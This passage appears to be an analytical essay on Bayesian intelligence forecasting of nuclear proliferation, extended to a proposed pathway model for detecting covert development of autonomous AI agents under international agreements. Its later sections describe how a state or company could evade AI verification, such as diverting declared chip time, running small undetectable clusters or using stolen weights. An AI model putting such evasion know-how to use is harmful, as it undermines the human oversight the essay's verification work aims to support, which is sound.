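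Alex Bollfrass compared US, British, and West and East German intelligence during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he reports an even better record for the US and British agencies. He calculates that their estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. The article doesn't give his scoring rule. One likely reason for the higher figure is that he also scored how well agencies tracked technical progress, which is easier to judge than intentions.

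Whether a forecast counts as a success can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass describes a 1969 British report predicting that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India tested a device five years and four months later. The forecast was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly surprised.

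Scholars also disagree about whether estimates have more often been too high or too low. Bollfrass finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, whom Koch interviewed for *Weapons grade*, sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. In Miller's data, false alarms outnumbered misses by 18 to 4 in 1957–58, but misses outnumbered false alarms by 13 to 8 afterwards. A study of intentions in the 1950s will therefore tend to find overestimates, while a study of technical progress in later decades may well find underestimates.

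### What made a programme hard to judge

Bollfrass found that agencies assessed larger and more complex programmes less accurately, especially those that produced nuclear energy. Large civil industries hide the signs of a weapons programme, as described in the first section. Collecting more information about these programmes didn't seem to solve the problem.

Programmes that relied heavily on imports were also harder to assess, which is a problem for the models because imports are one of their main indicators. British and US intelligence watched A. Q. Khan's purchases for Pakistan and still underestimated the country's progress.

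Stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better assessments. Even if inspectors only check declared sites, their presence makes it harder to hide other work. But agreements can give false reassurance. Before India's 1974 test, US, British and West German analysts assumed that India wouldn't use material from a foreign-supplied reactor for an explosion. British analysts had considered that India might evade the safeguards on its Canadian reactors, but they cut this from their report before sharing it with their allies. A network that treated the three countries' assessments as independent would have counted the same mistaken assumption three times.

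The physical evidence can also go unnoticed for years. The United States discovered Israel's reactor complex at Dimona in late 1960, at least two years after the excavation began. The historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, argue that pressure on the French and Norwegian suppliers a year or two earlier might have ended the project.

Governments' intentions were the hardest thing to judge. In the Indian and Argentine cases, analysts usually described current capabilities accurately. But more raw intelligence about intentions didn't reliably improve their forecasts, and sometimes the government itself hadn't decided.

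### Two opposite errors about Iraq

Assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes have been badly wrong in both directions. Before 1991, safeguards failed to detect a programme that nearly produced nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023). In 2003, US intelligence exaggerated Iraq's weapons programmes.

Both errors could come from the same entry in a probability table, the chance that inspectors find nothing even though a programme exists. Suppose an analyst in the 1980s gives Iraq a 20% chance of having a secret programme, and inspectors then find nothing. If the analyst believes inspectors would catch 90% of programmes, the probability falls to about 2%. But the inspectors were visiting declared sites. If their real chance of finding a hidden programme was 5%, the probability should have fallen only to 19%.

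By 2003 the analyst knows that Iraq has deceived inspectors before, and starts from a 70% probability that it has a programme. Inspectors with much wider powers again find nothing. If such inspections would detect 90% of programmes, the probability should drop to 19%. An analyst who remembers 1991 and assumes that they would detect only 10% will lower it only to 68%.

Bollfrass thinks Iraq probably contributed to the second error by being deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. Most tables leave out the possibility that an innocent state has a reason to look guilty.

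This makes Iraq a good case for a paired test. Elmore's run stops in January 1991. Continuing it to 2003 with the same tables would show whether a network that gave the first programme a high probability could also lower that probability once the programme no longer existed.

### The CIA's trial of 1967

In 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed a Bayesian simulation of how analysts might have handled recent crises. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* reports the one case the office had completed, the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The CIA had failed to warn that Soviet missiles were on their way to Cuba.

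The trial compared two hypotheses: that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba, and that it would expand military aid without sending them. As of January 1962, the analysts set the odds at 10 to 1 against missiles. The Soviet Union had never sent such weapons abroad, and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of the more than 200 agent and refugee reports of missiles in Cuba.

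They then gave a likelihood ratio to each event, not to each report, so that an event wouldn't count for more just because many people had reported it. If they doubted the reports, they weakened the ratio L with a reliability rating r between 0 and 1:

revised odds = prior odds × Lʳ

For example, Cuban officials had hinted at a dramatic change in the island's position by September. The analysts gave these hints a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, for an effect of about 1.22. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow pointed the other way, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, for an effect of about 0.86. Together, the two raised the odds by only 6%.

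By mid-September 1962, the calculation gave odds of 3 to 1 against missiles, or a 25% chance. That supported the estimate the agencies published at the time. By the end of the first week of October, the odds were even.

The trial is a weak success at best, because the September probability favoured the wrong conclusion and the October one was about 50%. But the speed at which the odds rose was informative. The evidence took more than eight months to multiply them by 3.3, then only about three weeks to multiply them by 3 again. A policymaker who saw this might have ordered more reconnaissance flights without waiting for the probability to pass 50%.

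The starting odds largely determined the final figure. The same evidence would have given a 63% chance of missiles in September if the analysts had begun at 2 to 1 against, but only 6% if they had begun at 50 to 1 against. Zlotnick recognised this problem and suggested that an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

### Why the tests settle so little

One case can rarely prove a probability wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The usual solution is to score many judgements together.

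Even ten cases are too few to test calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. With 100 such predictions, 50 or fewer would come true less than once in 10,000 tries. Most of the models were tested on fewer than ten cases. Miller got 199 by scoring the same countries repeatedly, and modellers could do the same by recording a network's answer for each country every year. The answers for one country would overlap heavily, so twenty of them would provide less evidence than twenty separate cases, but more than one final answer.

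Hindsight is harder to deal with. The CIA analysts of 1967 knew that the missiles had arrived. If they used ten pieces of evidence and this knowledge led them to set each ratio 10% too high, the final odds would be 2.6 times too high, though nobody would notice such a small bias in any single ratio. Without that bias, the September odds would have been about 8 to 1 against instead of 3 to 1 against.

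The experts behind the nuclear networks also knew how their cases had ended. Modellers could disguise the countries, but there have been so few programmes that a specialist would probably recognise Pakistan from what it bought. It would be safer to publish the probability tables first and then score them on cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

The tests also include too few states without a weapons programme. PNNL's propensity data are an exception, but the Texas A&M runs include none. In 1957–58, 18 of the intelligence analysts' 22 errors were false alarms, so testing the analysts only on France and China would have missed most of their errors. They wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each.

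Testing a network on a few innocent states wouldn't be enough either. If it raised no false alarms on nine innocent states, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% (at the usual 95% confidence level). To show that the rate was below 2%, modellers would need nearly 150 innocent cases without a false alarm. There are fewer than 200 countries, so they would have to use most of them or count some countries at several widely separated dates.

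### Are unproven models still useful?

The modellers' best reply is that writing out the reasoning helps even if nobody can prove the final probability is accurate. Zlotnick wanted analysts to list their evidence whether or not they did the arithmetic. If the list is very short, the analyst and the reader can see that the conclusion rests mainly on prior opinion. He also wanted analysts to repeat the calculation with different ratios. If a reasonable set of ratios contradicted the consensus, they would have to find out why.

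Some evidence suggests that people need this kind of check. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students read a series of events and judged how much more likely each was if war was coming. When those judgments together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the students typically put the odds at 2 to 1. They may have sensed that some events overlapped, which would partly justify their caution. But students were also too cautious when they drew poker chips from a box, where each draw was independent.

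Explicit probabilities would also be easier to score, which would help analysts identify wrong forecasts and learn from them. Miller had to leave out 54 of 253 assessments because they used words such as "might" or "possibly".

This is a good reason to keep a table of evidence, but not to trust the final number. US analysts improved from 49% to 87% correct without a Bayesian network, so a network would have to do better than a careful review of past mistakes. An agency could test whether it does by having two groups of analysts forecast the same events, one with a network and one with only a list of evidence.

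### When hiding becomes easier

A table can also go out of date. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) notes that most research treats the causes of proliferation as the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and the strategic environment has changed. Kaplow looks for changes by training statistical models on a moving window of years.

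Signs of a hidden programme can change too. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon secretly, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others detect it. They give each side an index, and the difference between them determines the chance of detection:

gap = concealment index − detection index

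chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The concealment index starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection index starts at 50 and rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved their methods after a crisis. In the ordinary version, it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" version, governments invest early and the detection index gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The moonshot version also raises the response of detection to the gap from 0.4 to 0.6.

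In the model, secret attempts occur at a rate of 5% a year. In some runs, this rate rises up to fourfold once hiding becomes much easier, because more states see an opportunity. The model multiplies the rate by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the results over ten years. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt in that period.

| Scenario and doubling time of concealment technology | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
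|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI, 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk if concealment improves slowly, but helps much less if concealment improves very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into export controls, restrictions on AI model weights (the files needed to run a model) and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

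These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say the index is not meant to predict anything. The results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. In the formula, the chance of detection falls from 98% when detection is 10 points ahead to 12% when concealment is 10 points ahead. In the Limited AI scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. That leaves 3.7 years in which a state has roughly a 90% chance of escaping detection, and 3.7 × 5% × 90% gives almost exactly the model's expected 0.17 undetected attempts. The crossover date depends on two starting values that nobody has measured.

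The growth rates are just as uncertain. The seven-month doubling time comes from progress in AI, but an AI system that gets twice as good at scientific tasks doesn't make a reactor twice as easy to hide. One of the sensitivity results also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. In their formula, this change lowers the chance of escaping detection from about 90% to 85%, which should reduce the risk by only about 6%.

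The basic point doesn't depend on these figures. Suppose a pathway model assumes inspectors would find nothing 10% of the time if a state had a programme, and 95% of the time if it didn't. A search that finds nothing then lowers the estimated probability of a programme from 5% to 0.6%. If better concealment raises that 10% to 90%, the same result lowers the probability only to 4.7%.

Positive signs change as well. In the first section, imports of precision machine tools had a likelihood ratio of 6, because 60% of programmes would import them compared with 10% of innocent states. If 3D printing let half of those programmes do without the imports, the ratio would fall to 3. An analyst who kept using the old table would be too suspicious when the imports appeared and too reassured when they didn't.

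## What a pathway model of autonomous agent development would contain

A brief search found no published Bayesian network or acquisition path model for the undeclared development of autonomous agents. The nearest match was Allison and Herzog's index of concealment against detection, which is about nuclear programmes. However, most of the parts for an AI version exist. Several groups have studied how governments could check compliance with an agreement to limit AI, and have listed the signs that a violation would leave. The model described below combines those parts, and nobody has tested it.

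Development counts as undeclared only if a rule requires the actor to declare it, and most agreements that would set such a rule are still proposals. Suppose that states have agreed to declare their AI chips and any work on autonomous agents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of actor who might break a similar agreement: a state with a secret project, an established AI company, and academics or other researchers with few resources. The model would need a separate prior for each. Inspectors already know where to find the company, but the main difficulty with a secret state project is discovering that it exists.

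The nuclear models of intent would help little in setting the company's prior. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often mention that private industry dominates AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. A country's alliances and military rivalries, which make up much of PNNL's propensity network, are poor evidence of what a company's board will decide.

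### Five stages and their signs

First, the actor secures computing power and staff. Second, it obtains a capable base model, which is a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of data but not for a particular job. Third, it trains the model to carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Fourth, it adds scaffolding, the software that passes the model's instructions to the tools, returns the results and keeps track of the task. Fifth, the actor uses the agent internally, for example to write code or do research, without releasing it.

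| Stage | Indicators | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and staff | Chip purchases, rentals and smuggling, power use, cooling equipment, building permits, hiring | An ordinary cloud or AI business |
| Base model | Heavy traffic between chips, chip time missing from the declared logs, theft of another developer's model | A permitted training run |
| Training for long tasks | New methods or data in the training code, unexplained gains when inspectors test a declared model | Improvements to a chatbot |
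| Agent software | Unreported scaffolding, research plans, experiment logs | Ordinary office automation |
| Internal use | Prohibited work in the model's inputs and outputs, unexplained data leaving the site | Staff using a permitted assistant |

Most of these indicators come from Scher's catalogue of 28 verification methods or from the measures that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares across eight proposals. The scaffolding indicator comes from *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which includes a sample rule that developers must report models and scaffolding during and after training. Whistleblowers and interviews could provide evidence at any stage. But if one employee reports on three stages, the modeller should treat those reports as one source, since the same person could be wrong about all three.

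In a nuclear programme, the middle of the pathway is the easiest part to observe, but in AI agent development it is the beginning. Scher points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and thinks that covert AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. At the last three stages, nearly all the evidence comes from inside the organisation. Inspectors could collect it at a company that has agreed to let them in, but for a secret project they would have to rely on evidence from the first stage and on people who reveal what they know.

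A secret AI project would also have fewer people who could leak information about it. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which calls people the leakiest part of any secret project. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. Such a small pool makes leaks less likely, but it also means that an agency could plausibly keep track of where most of the relevant experts work.

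The innocent explanations share a cause, as they did with the aerospace industry in the first section. A growing AI business buys chips, rents buildings and hires researchers at the same time, so the network needs a box for lawful growth with arrows to each of these signs. The agreement would change the probabilities in that box's tables. Scher informally expects a ban to cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Suppose 80% of actors with an undeclared project recruit specialists in training large models, compared with 20% of innocent technology firms, which gives recruitment a likelihood ratio of 4. If a ban reduces the 20% to 2%, the ratio rises to 40.

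In the last stage, internal use, an agent that can do AI research may speed up every earlier stage and replace some of the staff, which would weaken hiring as an indicator. The nuclear modellers didn't have this problem, because a finished weapon doesn't help anyone build a centrifuge plant. Drawing this effect as an arrow from internal use back to the first stage would create a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. The usual solution is to copy the network for each month and draw the arrow from internal use in one month to research in the next.

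### Four paths

The IAEA's four main kinds of step all have counterparts in AI.

| Path | Nuclear counterpart | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using declared chips for undeclared work | Diverting declared material | Logs of chip time, power and network measurements |
| Developing agents inside a project declared for something else | Misusing a declared facility | Code, research plans, staff, tests of the project's models |
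| Running a cluster that inspectors don't know about | Operating an undeclared facility | Chip sales, satellite images, electricity records, hiring |
| Getting a model's weights from outside | Illicit import | Security breaches at developers, procurement records, human sources |

The first two paths overlap, but they leave different evidence. An actor that diverts compute takes chip time away from its declared purpose, so the logs should contain discrepancies. A company that misuses a declared project may use exactly the chips it declared, with the staff and model that inspectors already know about, but train the model for something it hasn't reported. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the work itself.

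*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem in a similar way. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, that all use of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. These goals roughly match the first three paths. None specifically covers weights that come from outside, although a large enough operation using those weights would still need chips.

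For declared sites, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that later shows whether someone has changed the data. An auditor could demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. This would help monitor internal use as well as training, because even an agent that runs only inside the data centre has to receive tasks and send out results.

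Some of the source material for modelling hidden clusters and outside acquisition already exists. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has published guidance to help companies recognise schemes for diverting advanced chips, much as the Physical Model lists goods that point to a nuclear process. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show the military acquiring advanced US chips, as well as models that developers had trained on US chips or distilled from US models by training on their outputs.

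Open records like these may become less useful. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will flood public information with noise and so make human sources more important. In the network, this would move the likelihood ratios of documents and online posts towards 1.

Each path should have its own yes-or-no box, unlike the enrichment methods in Elmore's network, because an AI developer could combine paths. For example, it could acquire weights from outside and then train them further on declared chips.

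### What outsiders can see at each size

How easily outsiders could find an undeclared cluster depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What the site looks like | If nobody hides it | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large industrial site | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
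| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooling plant on a fairly small building | Mostly detectable | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive feature | No distinctive feature |

The important change in cooling equipment is between clusters of 10,000 and 1,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket.

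The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records could help if the utility cooperates, but a steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

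Sales records are a separate source of evidence. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would still be missing. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing which company owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch's separate catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

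### Compute as fissile material

Several works that Hatz reviews propose controlling AI chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. The comparison is strongest on supply. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. In this respect AI is easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because a state with its own uranium mine can start a weapons programme without importing any material.

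The comparison is much weaker on accounting. Fissile material that a state has put into a weapon is missing from its stores, and inspectors can find the gap by weighing what is left. A chip used last month for a forbidden training run is still in its rack and may be serving customers today, so counting chips isn't enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

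A small error in this register can hide a lot of computation. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum speed, a declared data centre with 10,000 of them could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations by diverting 10% of its chip time for a year. That exceeds the limit two of the proposed agreements would set for an entire training run. Inspectors who counted the chips would find none missing, and they would have no clear evidence of a violation unless they could account for chip time to well within 10%.

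Chips also give off no radiation, a point Hatz takes from earlier work on compute governance. Inspectors who enter a nuclear plant can detect tiny traces of material that shouldn't be there. After a forbidden training run, the main trace is the model itself, which the developer can store on an ordinary disk.

### Weights that skip the early stages

A state that receives a complete weapon from abroad skips most of the steps in the nuclear pathway, but this is rare, partly because the supplier is left with one weapon fewer. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its own copy, and anyone can make more. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Theft of weights also leaves the owner with the original, so the kind of inventory that would expose missing plutonium would not detect it.

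An actor that already has the weights of a capable model can skip the second stage and much of the first, so finding no large training run is weaker evidence that the actor has no agent project. Suppose the prior probability that an organisation has an undeclared agent project is 10%, and that inspectors would notice 90% of large training runs. If every project had to train its own base model, finding no training run would lower the probability to 1.1%. If 70% of projects started from somebody else's weights, it would fall only to 7.5%.

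It isn't clear how far this shortcut can take a project. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, lists two relevant open questions: whether developers will be able to tell early on that they can prevent the theft of weights, and how much capability a project could gain through distillation. The network could represent the shortcut as a box for the best model available from outside, with an arrow to the second stage. An analyst would have to update this box whenever a developer publishes a stronger model, which would raise every actor's probability of reaching the later stages with a hidden project.

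### Turning a tool into an agent

To turn spent reactor fuel into weapons material, a state needs a reprocessing plant, and outsiders can look for signs that it is building one. A developer may not need a new site to turn a chatbot into an agent, because it can do the extra training on the same chips it used for the chatbot, and the scaffolding is ordinary software.

One of the more promising ways to restore a physical difference is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips that are closely connected to each other but have only a very slow link to the outside. Each group could produce text for users but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run, so the limit would block the second stage. It would do much less against the fifth, because an agent also works by producing text, including the commands that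 operate its tools. It might also fail to stop the third stage if the model were small enough to train within one group.

Measuring the ratio of compute spent on training to compute spent on use has the same weakness. *A system overview* argues that neither this ratio nor the total amount of training is enough to catch covert development. When a developer trains a model on long tasks, much of the compute is used to run the model as it attempts them, which from outside looks a lot like customers using it. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were working on.

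The nuclear map has a similar step, weapon design, which also takes place in ordinary buildings and leaves few signs. But a weapon design is useless to a state without fissile material, so inspectors can concentrate on the material. An AI developer that runs a permitted chatbot already has the chips and the model, so it is much closer to the end of the path than a country with a power reactor.

### No significant quantity

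The IAEA can say roughly how much nuclear material makes a weapon possible, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to limit the number of operations in a training run, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁵, and Aguirre would set it at 10²⁷, as would Miotti and colleagues.

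The choice largely determines whether satellites are useful. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
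| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

If training a dangerous agent takes 10²⁷ operations, a violator needs close to 100,000 chips to finish within a year, and that many are difficult to hide. If it takes only 10²⁴, a thousand chips could finish in a month, and satellites probably won't find them. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. A cluster of 100 chips could perform that many in 29 days.

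The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed much the same for decades because it depends on physics. But the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that regulators will have to keep lowering the limit. If the requirement fell by a factor of three every year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 10²⁴ after about two years.

Computing operations are also only a proxy for autonomy, which the model is supposed to detect. Unlike having enough material for a weapon, autonomy comes in degrees. The model's builders would have to define the last stage by what an agent can do, such as completing a certain kind of task without help, before they could say how much compute it takes.

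### Five years against four months

The IAEA's five-year limit for plausible paths would exclude almost nothing in AI. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the length of task leading models can usually complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles about every four months. Anthropic gives a similar figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At that rate, task length would double 15 times in five years, increasing about 33,000 times, from an hour's work to about 16 years of full-time work.

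That extrapolation may be badly wrong. The research organisation METR, whose measurements underlie the first estimate, considers its current tests unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. But even a much slower trend would make a five-year list useless for setting priorities, because nearly every actor would be on it for nearly every path. A one-year limit would be more selective, but the length of tasks would still grow eightfold within the year, so analysts would have to revise the list every few months.

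For a nuclear path, analysts estimate how fast the state could build the missing plant. An actor that plans to use open-weight models mostly waits for somebody else to release them. If the best open models are a year behind the leading ones, the actor can have last year's leading capability as soon as it has the chips to run it, however weak its own engineers are. The time estimate would then depend mainly on the gap between open and closed models, which is the same for everyone, and the kind of assessment the IAEA makes of a country's industry would be much less useful.

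### Is compute really a bottleneck?

How much a pathway model could detect depends on whether a hidden project needs a lot of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the case that it does and that others would notice. Most AI chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and the rest can be traced through chip makers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and Chinese governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

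A project using only the rest would be slow. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make progress six times slower during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the relationship held for a second tenfold cut, a project with 1% of the compute would be 36 times slower, with a range of roughly 12 to 64.

The argument against this is that better algorithms could make large clusters unnecessary. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that around half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter thinks that researchers who can share ideas freely will probably discover an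 algorithm that gives superhuman abilities on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would then fail even if nobody hid any hardware.

Another commenter replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Scher reports some support for this view. Practitioners say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales.

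Barnett's finding and the 90% figure can both be right, because one counts innovations and the other concerns how much they improve efficiency. Suppose ten innovations from small experiments each make training 1.2 times as efficient, and two others each make it ten times as efficient, but only in very large runs. Five out of six innovations then need few chips, but together those ten improve efficiency only about sixfold, while the other two improve it a hundredfold. A hidden project with a small cluster would get the sixfold gain and miss the hundredfold one. This is reassuring as long as future progress resembles past progress, but past results couldn't show how well a completely new method would work on a small cluster.

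A modeller would also have to know which policy was in force before filling in the tables for compute. The AI Futures Project would let the world's stock of chips grow while holding back algorithms, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. But as the stock grew, the small share that nobody can trace would make a larger hidden cluster. Capping the number of chips and letting algorithms improve would keep that cluster small, but over time a covert project would need fewer chips to break the agreement.

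The two sides also tend to worry about different dangers. If the worry is that a hidden project will overtake the declared ones, its share of compute matters most. The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, which doesn't look like enough to overtake them. If the worry is that the project will build any agent above a certain level of autonomy, the number of chips matters more than the share. A commenter gives the group's median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply adds that this is before allowing for detection. At the speed assumed above, that many chips working together would pass the highest of the proposed limits in 19 days.

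## Putting numbers on an agent model and testing it

Most of the numbers in an agent model would have to come from judgement, as they did in the nuclear models. Some people have already made such judgements about covert AI projects. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, has a branch in which China signs the agreement but runs a covert project.

### The AI Futures estimate

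In that branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with around half of them used for AI research and development. The agreement takes full effect in early 2030.

A reader worked out from the scenario's dates that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive in 2031 without an agreement, but that the covert project would not reach it until about 2044. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when the agreement makes research public and the project could copy everyone else's algorithms. A co-author of the scenario replied that compute drives progress and the project has very little compute. There is also less to copy, because Plan A holds back algorithms.

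The scenario's 14 years is shorter than the group's rule of thumb would suggest. Under that rule, a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower. The covert project has 1/200 of the compute that the world uses for AI research, so if the rule held for such a large cut, the project would be about 60 times slower and would take about 60 years. Even the fast end of the group's range, 3.5 times slower for each tenfold cut, gives 18 years.

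There are at least two possible reasons. Companies in a race divide the world's chips between them, so the right comparison may be with one company's share. Or the covert project may gain a lot from published algorithms, in which case publishing less would slow it down. The AI Futures Project says many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

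### Hidden, and fast enough

The scenario gives the covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. A pathway model needs the probability of staying hidden separately, and the combined figure doesn't determine it. A combined chance of 10% could mean a 30% chance of staying hidden and, if the project does, a one in three chance of being fast enough, or it could mean a 90% chance of staying hidden and then a one in nine chance of being fast enough.

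If an inspector starts with a 20% prior that a covert project exists, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 7% in the first case but only to 18% in the second.

The same reader objects that China might want the agreement simply because it slows America down, so a covert project could be worthwhile even if it never wins. This objection affects the prior probability that China cheats, not the 10%, which is about whether cheating would succeed. I'm not sure it raises the prior, because signing slows America whether or not China cheats, and a covert project that was discovered could end the agreement.

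Other readers disagree about whether anyone would try. One thinks governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to break it. Another replies that each side would still gain power from an AI slightly better than the agreement allows, however low the limit. The first answers that countries sometimes keep agreements even when they would gain by cheating.

The first of these readers also puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. The estimate is for a world where governments have dismantled the supply chain for advanced chips, and it has no time limit. If the chance is 70% over ten years and the risk is the same every year, a two-year project has a 79% chance of staying hidden throughout, while a 14-year project has a 19% chance. A better algorithm would therefore speed up a covert project and also give others less time to find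 it.

Slow projects may also run out of hardware. The same reader believes AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If they last five years on average and fail at a constant rate, a project that started with 500,000 chips and couldn't replace them would have about 70,000 left after ten years.

By 2040, the scenario's inspectors are very confident that there is no covert project, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can audit AI systems without exposing secrets. One author estimates about a two in three chance that such lie detectors would exist if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts. An author also says that others would very likely detect a project of this size without the new technology, though with less confidence.

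In this argument, nuclear history is mainly evidence of how long agreements last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear arsenals for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. We can use these durations to estimate how long inspectors might have to search, but not how often they would succeed.

### Other estimates

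Chip smuggling provides some evidence about actual attempts to hide compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000.

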